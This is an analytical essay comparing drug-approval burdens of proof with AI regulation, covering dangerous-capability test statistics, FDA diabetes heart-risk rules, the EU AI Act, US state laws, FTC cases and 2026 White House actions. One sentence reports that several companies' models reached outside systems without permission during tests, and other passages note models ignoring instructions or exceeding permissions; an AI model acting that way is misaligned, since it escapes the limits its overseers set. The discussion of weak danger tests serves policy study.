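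| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The true rate could be much lower than these limits, or even zero. But if the developer bears the burden of proof, it can claim only what it has shown.

Small success rates matter because attackers can keep trying. At a success rate of 3 percent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, if a thousand people each make 100 attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds. Regulators might accept a side effect that rare because each case harms one patient, but one successful attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people.

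Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 30 testers each try one trick, worded in 100 different ways. If the wording makes little difference, their 3,000 failed attempts count as only about 30, and the upper limit on the success rate is about 10 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Attackers also learn from their failures, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it. The rule holds only if future attempts resemble past ones, so even 300,000 failed automated requests would not prove a success rate below 1 in 100,000.

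Developers do not always have to rely on counting test attempts. Engineers can be confident that a bridge will hold without building thousands of copies, because they understand how bridges carry loads. Similarly, a model's failure at even the easiest step of making a weapon is good evidence that it cannot manage the rest. If a model can do most of the steps, the developer has to rely much more on the number and variety of the testers' attempts.

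### Which way a weak test errs

A trial that is too small usually fails to show a benefit. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who recover from 50 to 60 percent. A trial with 50 patients in each group would detect this only about one time in six, while a trial with 500 in each group would detect it about nine times in ten. The maker needs a favourable result to sell the drug, so it has a good reason to pay for the larger trial.

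In a danger test, by contrast, a developer benefits from a small test if it may release the model whenever testers find nothing. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts. Testers who make 50 attempts have a 61 percent chance of seeing no success, while testers who make 500 have a chance of less than 1 percent.

A regulator can remove this advantage by requiring the developer to show that the highest plausible rate is below a set limit. Fifty clean attempts show only that the rate is below about 6 percent. If the limit were 1 percent, the developer would need at least 300 clean attempts.

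Carelessness usually makes it harder for a researcher to show that a new treatment is better. But a trial meant to show only that the treatment is not much worse can "reward the careless", as Schumi and Wittes (2011) write in *Through the looking glass*. They imagine a trial in which the random assignment goes so wrong that half the patients in each group take the new drug and half take the old one. The groups would have similar results however different the drugs are.

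If this happened in a trial of a drug that doubles the yearly rate of heart attacks from 2 to 4 percent, both groups would have a rate of about 3 percent. With 20,000 patients, the researchers would count about 600 heart attacks and conclude with 95 percent confidence that the drug raises the risk by no more than about 17 percent. A larger trial would make them more confident of this false conclusion.

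If a software fault stops an AI model from running any code during a hacking test, the model will fail every time, and 10,000 failures will look like very strong evidence of safety. In medicine, under FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a finding that a new drug is no worse than an old one is evidence that it works only if the trial could have distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones. AI testers could check their test by giving the same tasks to a person or another model known to be able to do them, and if these fail too, the test is broken.

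Careless efficacy tests sometimes help the maker. Schumi and Wittes note that researchers who handle missing data badly can make a poor treatment look better than it is. Patients who guess that they are taking the real drug may also try harder, and the FDA's draft guidance describes this as a serious problem if the trial measures how far they can walk in six minutes. Epic's favourable figures for its first sepsis model came partly from a convenient definition of sepsis. A regulator therefore has to check the quality of both efficacy and hazard tests. It can expect makers to find and fix faults that hide a benefit, but they have much less reason to look for faults that hide a danger.

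### How the FDA limited heart risk in diabetes drugs

Drug law also requires companies to exclude hazards, and in 2008 the FDA set numerical limits for one such requirement. Until then, companies could win approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, in trials that typically lasted three to six months. Those trials recorded too few heart attacks to show whether a drug caused them, although heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes.

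FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance on drugs for type 2 diabetes, asked companies to compare rates of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death between patients on the new drug and a control group. Independent experts would decide which events counted, without knowing which treatment each patient had taken. Companies were to include older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks and are likely to take the drug once it is on sale. The guidance did not cover type 1 diabetes, because those patients need insulin immediately to stay alive.

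The result was a risk ratio, the rate of these events on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The upper end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval determined what the company could do next.

| Upper end of the interval | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | Collect more evidence before applying, if necessary from a large safety trial |
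| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Show that the benefits outweighed the risks, then generally run a trial after approval to bring the figure below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Show that the benefits outweighed the risks, usually with no further heart trial |

The FDA added that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8. The interval would then run from about 1.25 to 1.8, so the trial would show that the drug probably does harm, but not enough to cross the limit. Schumi and Wittes describe the same oddity in other trials, where a large study can prove that a treatment is both worse than the old one and "not unacceptably worse".

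The stricter limit needs much more evidence. If the two groups are the same size and have the same number of events, the upper end is approximately e^(3.92/√*E*), where *E* is the total number of events. It falls below 1.8 at about 45 events and below 1.3 at about 224. Chance can make even a harmless drug look slightly harmful, so a company that wanted a 90 percent chance of passing would plan for about 122 events under the looser limit and about 611 under the stricter one. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, that means following about 6,100 patients for a year in the first case and about 30,500 in the second.

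Neither limit required a drug to be free of risk. If 20 in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack or stroke in a year anyway, a ratio of 1.3 would raise that number to 26. A drug that caused five extra events per 1,000 patients each year could pass, and a million users would then have 5,000 extra heart attacks or strokes a year.

The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020. By then companies had completed many of the heart trials. None had found a higher risk of ischemic events, which result from blocked blood flow, and some had found a lower risk. The agency approved two of the drugs, Jardiance and Victoza, for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death, according to RAPS.

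Its replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), is a draft that sets a minimum amount of testing instead of a limit on the risk ratio. Under the draft, companies should collect at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug in late-stage trials (one patient-year is one patient taking it for one year). At least 1,500 patients should take it for a year and at least 500 for two years. The trials should also include at least 600 people who already have cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with chronic kidney disease. The FDA may still ask a company to rule out a particular degree of risk if it has a specific reason for concern.

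The FDA made companies spend years looking for a danger that apparently did not exist, but nobody knew that in 2008. The trials also revealed that some of the drugs prevent deaths, which short studies of blood sugar could not have shown. The FDA could relax the rule because it had the results of many trials. The rule was practical because heart attacks are common among these patients, so companies could count them.

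### What a similar rule for AI would need

A rule like this for AI would have to name a harm, choose a comparison group and set a tolerated margin. "Catastrophe" is too vague to measure, so a regulator could use the risk models of Goemans and colleagues and ask, for example, whether people with basic scientific training can use an AI model to make a known virus.

The comparison group might be similar people who have a search engine but not the model. The margin would be the largest increase in success the regulator would accept.

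Suppose 10 percent of volunteers can complete a harmless proxy task with a search engine alone. If volunteers with the model did equally well, a trial would need about 400 people to keep the upper limit on the risk ratio below 1.8, and about 2,000 to keep it below 1.3. At the $150 an hour that METR paid programmers in its first trial, 2,000 people working 40 hours each would cost $12 million. That is a lot for a start-up, but less than the cheapest pivotal drug trial in Prasad and Makary's estimate.

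If nobody in the comparison group can complete the task, the testers cannot calculate a ratio without dividing by zero. The regulator would then need an absolute limit, such as one success per 100 people. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the model meets that limit would require 300 volunteers to use it and all fail.

These trials would be less informative than the heart trials in one important respect, because AI testers would have to count successes on a proxy task, whereas diabetes researchers counted real heart attacks. Goemans and colleagues also point out that volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers, and that a model might let attackers strike more often without making them more skilled. A trial that gave each volunteer one task would not detect that increase in frequency.

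The comparison group can also change over time. Schumi and Wittes warn of "biocreep", in which drug B is not much worse than drug A, C is not much worse than B, and C is no better than a placebo. The same could happen with AI if developers compared each new model with the models already available, as OpenAI partly did with gpt-oss. If each of five releases were 1.3 times as dangerous as the one before, the last would be 3.7 times as dangerous as the original model. A regulator could prevent this by always comparing people who have the new model with people who have no AI model.

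Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on overall risk because they think nobody can yet measure it reliably for frontier AI. They also note that several risks, each acceptable alone, might be unacceptable together. Both points count against claiming to know the yearly chance of a catastrophe, but they count less against a numerical limit on a model's score on a proxy task, which testers can measure. The regulator would still have to judge how well the task predicts the real danger, but everyone would know in advance what result counts as a failure.

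### When a high score is a warning

A high score is a success in an efficacy test but a warning in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The ability to find software flaws can be both a benefit and a danger, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview. A company could use the same test result in an advertisement and in a report on the model's dangers.

A company will look for the best prompts, provide good tools and spend generously on computing when it wants a score to advertise, but it benefits from skipping all of this when it tests for danger. The company that made the invented model Heron could truthfully give customers the model's score at $1,000 an exercise and give a regulator its much lower score at $5.

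One remedy would be to require developers to test for danger with at least the tools and computing budget they used to get their best advertised results. This would work for hacking and AI research, where companies want to show what their models can do. It would help less with biological weapons, because no company advertises that ability. A regulator might still be able to use companies' claims about ordinary laboratory work as a comparison.

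As models improve, developers can more easily prove their efficacy but find it harder to rule out hazards. However, a product's usefulness and its danger do not always rise together. In the grid below, "dangerous" means able to help someone cause a catastrophe.

| | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | The software in the Swedish mammography trial | Claude Mythos Preview |
| **Does not work well enough** | Epic's first sepsis model | An invented tutoring program that teaches pupils nothing but runs on a model that can plan attacks |

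A regulator that required only proof of efficacy would stop the sepsis model and the tutoring program but allow Mythos Preview, just as the same rule would have allowed thalidomide. One that required only hazard exclusion would stop Mythos Preview and the tutoring program but allow the sepsis model, which can harm patients by missing their illness but would not help a terrorist.

If the regulator refuses the tutoring program because pupils learn nothing from it, attackers can still use the underlying model through other products. Refusing a useless product protects the people who would have relied on it, but it removes the danger only if the regulator also deals with the model.

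### Whether one burden can replace the other

Developers would have less to prove if proof of safety made proof of benefit unnecessary, or the reverse.

Drug regulators judge a drug's danger in light of its benefit. Under the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), a guidance on safety testing, the agency will generally accept less risk, and less uncertainty about that risk, from a drug with fewer proven benefits. Companies may therefore need to test more people if a drug's benefit is small, uncertain or limited to a fraction of those who take it. They can usually test fewer if the disease is deadly and has no good treatment. On this view, a regulator would need some idea of what an AI model is good for before deciding whether to ask its developer for 300 clean attempts or 300,000.

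Regulators often set safety limits without weighing the benefits of each product. A limit on lead in household paint, for example, applies to every brand. An AI regulator could similarly set one limit for all frontier models. This would be quicker than weighing each model's benefits, and companies could not win permission for a dangerous model by exaggerating its benefits. But the regulator would have to make the limit strict enough for the least useful model, and would then block some models whose benefits justified a greater risk.

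Some people would argue that no benefit could outweigh the largest harms. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have used the model or agreed to the risk. The FDA can withdraw a drug after it has injured its first patients, but withdrawing a model would not stop a pandemic that had already begun.

Taken literally, this position would ban every capable model, because testing can never reduce the highest plausible risk to zero. Suppose tests show that a model has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would kill a million people. That is at most ten expected deaths a year. If the model's medical uses save 100 lives a year, a regulator who simply counts lives would allow it.

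The least reliable part of this calculation is the estimate of the risk. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the model causes 100 expected deaths a year, which cancels the whole benefit. A tenfold error is easy to make when testers' attempts are not independent and nobody knows how many attackers there will be. A cautious regulator could therefore set a maximum risk that no benefit can override, and weigh benefits only for models below it. Choosing that maximum would still require judging what society gains from such models as a group.

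Proof of efficacy is even less able to replace hazard exclusion, because researchers usually choose a trial's size to detect benefits rather than risks, as an FDA presentation notes. For a drug taken long-term for a condition that isn't life-threatening, the 2005 guidance generally recommends that at least 1,500 people take it before approval. If none of them has a particular reaction, that reaction could still affect up to one patient in 500. The guidance accepts that some risks will appear only after tens of thousands or millions of people have taken a drug.

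A larger trial would not solve the problem for AI. If a particular kind of accident never happened among the 53,000 women in the AI group of the Swedish trial, its rate is probably below about 1 in 18,000. But the trial provides no evidence about deliberate misuse, because none of the radiologists was trying to misuse the software. Volunteers in a trial of a general-purpose model would also be using it for its intended task. They might discover that it ignores instructions or exceeds its permissions, but probably not that it can help make a weapon.

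Tests for danger can sometimes reveal a benefit, as the heart trials did. Those trials compared deaths among patients taking a drug with deaths in a control group, so they could show either an increase or a decrease. Most dangerous-capability evaluations measure only what a model can do. A developer could use one to learn that its model is good at finding software flaws, but would need a different study to learn whether hospitals or power companies that use the model are hacked less often.

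## What laws and commitments ask developers to show

At the end of 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States required developers of frontier models to prove that a model is useful before selling it. The rules for these models concern dangers, and most of them require developers to publish plans and report accidents rather than prove anything. The EU's AI Act includes a requirement closer to proving efficacy, but that requirement applies to other kinds of AI system, and lawmakers postponed it in 2026.

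### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. It classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, including software for hiring, education, policing, credit and insurance, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and toys. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

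Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to be robust, meaning that it keeps working despite errors or unexpected inputs. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. It must also set measures and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them.

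Meeting these duties resembles making an efficacy claim. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to state that purpose, measure how accurately the program ranks people, and disclose, where relevant, how well it works for particular groups. A program that chose applicants at random could pass a typical American bias audit but would do badly on the accuracy measurement.

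However, the company has considerable freedom to decide what counts as accurate. If it defines accuracy as agreement with recruiters' past decisions, a program that copies poor recruiters will score well. The company also doesn't have to show that employers who use the program end up with better staff, so accuracy is only a surrogate for benefit, as in medical AI.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not require them to show that a model is accurate or useful.

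A voluntary code of practice adds detail to Article 55. Developers who sign it examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they wrote themselves. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but Article 55 still binds it.

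The two sets of duties probably differ because it is hard to name a single use for a general-purpose model. A company that builds a hiring program on someone else's model has to meet the accuracy duties, and the model's developer has to give that company documentation.

### What the EU delayed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendments did not change the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The EU therefore postponed the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring proof of efficacy and kept the part about large-scale dangers on schedule.

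The official reason was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a published European standard can presume it complies with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date. Without the others, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means.

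The lack of standards did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, though. The European Commission had not even requested standards for those models by then, and the code of practice served as a substitute.

The Act is also more lenient toward existing products than American drug law was toward older drugs. A company that lawfully sold a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Cooley gives a deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The European Parliament expects every high-risk rule to apply by August 2028, so the later date probably applies to older systems. Governments could then keep using untested welfare or policing software for years.

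The amendments did add one burden about a hazard. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell an AI system in the EU for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such material without significant technical changes, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. A company can realistically support this hazard-exclusion claim because it covers foreseeable misuse but does not require proof that no user will ever succeed.

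### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which California and New York define as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When developers release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in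 imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

California's law does not set an acceptable level of risk. A developer that published a weak framework and followed it would comply, although it could not lawfully make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The developer must also list each new model's intended uses, which is one part of an efficacy claim, but it does not have to show that the model works well for any of them.

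New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the default for a model that failed the test would have been no release. Later amendments, which brought the law closer to California's, removed that ban.

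An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own safety plan, which readers could not detect from the published plan alone.

None of the three laws requires proof of benefit. Incident reports resemble doctors' reports of side effects and should help officials notice patterns that no single company can see. But they arrive after something has gone wrong, so they are better suited to small, repeated failures than to a one-time catastrophe.

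### Consumer protection as a limited efficacy burden

US consumer-protection law covers whether products work, but usually only after a seller has claimed that they do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Under its 1984 policy statement on advertising, a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim about a product before making it.

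The amount of evidence the FTC expects depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For claims about health benefits, the FTC generally expects randomized controlled trials. A company that advertises faster invoicing software could probably rely on a much simpler test.

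In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy. The FTC alleged that in independent testing the tool was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance, because the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, imposed no fine but prohibits Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

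DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC finalized its order in February 2025. The order bars the company from claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

In both cases, the company promised a specific benefit that it could have tested. Unlike the officials who pursued Banbar, a false diabetes cure of the 1930s, the FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to cheat anyone. But a company does not have to show anyone its evidence before selling the product, and if the company fights the case, the FTC has to prove that the evidence was inadequate. A company that loses can usually keep selling the product if it changes the advertisements.

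The FTC can ask for the tests behind "98 percent accurate", but a company that makes only vague promises avoids the burden.

The rule about claims also does little to protect people who never saw the advertisement. A student whose teacher uses a poor detector to accuse them of cheating, for example, has been wronged by a product that someone else bought. The FTC can sometimes use its power over unfair practices instead, as it did in 2023, again after people had been harmed. It moved to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years because the software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

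### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

The federal debate in 2026 began with fears about hacking. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order on new AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as wanting a "clear roadmap" for models that might create security vulnerabilities. Under that roadmap, developers would release the models only after the models had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

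President Trump withdrew a draft order later that month, hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a revised version on June 2. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the revision shortened the review period from 90 days to 30 and included a clause against compulsory approval. Review was voluntary in both versions.

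The order told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide, in consultation with other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models" (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The developer of such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Latham & Watkins points out that this period comes before release to "trusted partners", whom developers and officials choose together, rather than before public release.

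Under the final clause, nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Levi and colleagues add that the order sets no penalty for developers who don't participate, although those developers might lose government contracts or early access to federal security resources.

The order lacks most elements of a burden of proof. The government measures the model, so the developer does not have to show anything. The threshold may never become public, and a company may have to ask officials whether its model has crossed it. The order does not specify what result would make a model safe enough to release, or what should happen if officials find a danger during the 30 days.

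### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable

Within weeks, the government forced two models off the market without a licensing law. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls, which are legal limits on giving technology to foreigners. The controls barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said this was too complex to enforce and shut the models down for everyone.

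Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute gives this account in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). He opposes the policy, but some of the details come from Anthropic, which said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. Another company had then reported a jailbreak. According to Londoño, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

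Anthropic negotiated privately with the White House, and by mid-July Fable was back on sale. It had new safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request.

Drug companies face much stricter rules but know more about them. When the FDA rejected the evidence for antibacterial soap, it published its reasons and answered objections. The public still does not know what Fable did wrong or which of the changes made it acceptable.

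### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, the president of OpenAI and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. In December, the White House listed xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Several of the companies had disclosed shortly before the signing that their models had reached outside systems without permission during tests.

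*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

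The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord's text leaves open later laws and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

A week later, in a podcast on October 6, Geoffrey Hinton went further and called for FDA-style approval. According to 凤凰网, he argued that people are already using AI to improve AI, and guessed that the situation could become much worse within a year or two.

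The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the government's AI task force on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the White House's statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and aims to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

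Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start without knowing which standards the company must meet.

The accord does not define who may be an auditor or what independence requires. Avani Desai makes this objection in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article. A firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them, or accept an assignment that leaves out the main dangers. The objection is sound, because two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Desai does, however, run a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them.

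### The burdens compared

The table applies the five parts of a burden to the laws and commitments in place at the end of 2026, including those not yet in effect.

| Law or commitment | Who bears the burden | What they must show | Standard | When | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | The system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose | "Appropriate" accuracy; most technical standards unfinished | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No lawful sale; authorities can order withdrawal |
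| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer | It has evaluated the model and reduced systemic risks | Up-to-date methods, with a voluntary code as a guide | Before and after release, since August 2025 | Fines; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly large frontier developers | They have a public safety framework and report incidents; Illinois adds audits | Largely the developer's own framework | California since January 2026, the others from January 2027; audits from 2028 | Mainly penalties after a violation |
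| FTC rule on advertising claims | The seller | It had evidence for its objective claims | A "reasonable basis", which varies by product and claim | Before making the claim, but the FTC usually checks after sale | The seller must stop making the claim and may have to pay |
| June 2 executive order | Developers who volunteer | Nothing; the government measures hacking ability | Classified | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not stated |
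| White House accord | Six companies | Their safety controls work | Internal standards, due by January 31, 2027 | During training and use | The company should fix the problem; no penalty |

Companies' own safety frameworks matter more than they appear to in the table, because developers write many of the rules they must follow under the state laws and the EU's code of practice. AI medical devices fall under a separate, stricter system. Their makers need the FDA's permission to sell most products but rarely have to run a trial.

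### The missing half of drug law

Only the EU's high-risk rules and US consumer-protection law address whether a product works, and neither requires the developer of a frontier model to prove a benefit before sale. Hassett wanted models "proven safe", Hinton wants companies to convince a regulator that their models are safe, and the accord concerns safety controls. None of the three includes a requirement to prove efficacy, which Congress added to drug law in 1962.

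Some older proposals for an "FDA for AI" included proof of efficacy. The AI Now Institute traces calls for such an agency to 2017 and reprints several. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* compares algorithms with complex drugs that the FDA vets "for safety and efficacy". Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell called for drug-style trials of algorithms.

Opponents of approval also leave out efficacy. Londoño describes the FDA as an agency that must decide on technical grounds "tied to specific risks", but the FDA also decides whether drugs work. Anyone who copies only its review of risks leaves out the efficacy test, which more late-stage drugs fail than the safety test.

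The omission is understandable, because Mythos alarmed officials by being so good at finding software flaws that demanding proof it worked would have seemed pointless. But this ability benefits defenders only if they repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

The June order directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing flaws. It was based on the assumption that defenders would benefit, which officials could test. If there were too few tools for every hospital that wanted one, the government could choose the first recipients at random and compare how quickly they and the hospitals still waiting repaired known flaws.

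Evidence like this would also have helped with Fable. A drug regulator that suspends a medicine has to consider the patients who depend on it. Londoño argues that Fable's withdrawal interrupted work at businesses worldwide, but the government did not publish any comparison of their losses with the danger the withdrawal prevented.

### Arguments over licensing

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose licensing. In an article that the AI Now Institute quotes, they call an approval system for algorithms a "recipe for technological stagnation" and argue that it would threaten the success the United States has had in the digital economy over the past 25 years. They also object to compulsory audits and impact statements.

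Their argument resembles the complaint about drug lag. It is persuasive for ordinary software, which firms have been able to release, test on customers and repair, but weaker for a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, because the first failure could be too large to repair. The past 25 years provide little evidence about that danger, since no earlier software had such abilities.

Londoño repeats Cato's objection that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. He also expects large companies to gain influence over their regulator. The AI Now Institute, which wants much more regulation than Cato does, shares that concern. It adds that approval could turn into "check-box certification", in which companies complete the paperwork and officials neglect existing laws.

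But Londoño thinks the government's informal process is even worse than a licensing law. If Congress set up the system, officials would have to publish their reasons, companies could appeal, and everyone would know the limits of the government's power. He wants Congress to write clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

He goes too far in arguing that the Fable episode shows what happens to companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests. Anthropic says it had cooperated with testing, and he repeats that account. If that is right, cooperation did not protect the company, which is arguably a stronger objection to a process without fixed rules.

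An article in Just Security argues for compulsory review because a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". The laboratories that cooperate now may change their minds, and others may be reckless or controlled by a foreign adversary. The author works for Michael Posner, who had himself proposed an FDA-style system, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Under the accord, a signatory that misses a deadline only breaks a promise, and a company that never signed has made no promise.

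The article accepts that the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug has a fixed formula, whereas a model behaves differently when people retrain it, trick it or connect it to other systems. It therefore proposes starting with hacking, where test results are fairly clear because a model either exploits a real flaw or does not. Officials could attach a legal duty to the benchmark that the June order created.

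Even if each exercise has a clear answer, a regulator would still have to decide where to put the threshold. Scores on hacking tests rise with the computing budget, so the regulator would have to fix the budget as well as the passing score. It would also have to reveal enough about the test for companies to challenge a result, which is difficult while the benchmark is classified. Even a binding law would not apply to a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights abroad, although it could stop companies from selling the model in the United States.

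Londoño and Just Security disagree about how much approval the government should require, but both object to decisions that depend on the goodwill of companies and officials. A law that set a public standard, required written reasons for decisions and gave a right of appeal would partly address both objections. Congress could also require the regulator to consider evidence of a model's benefits before restricting it, though neither proposes this.
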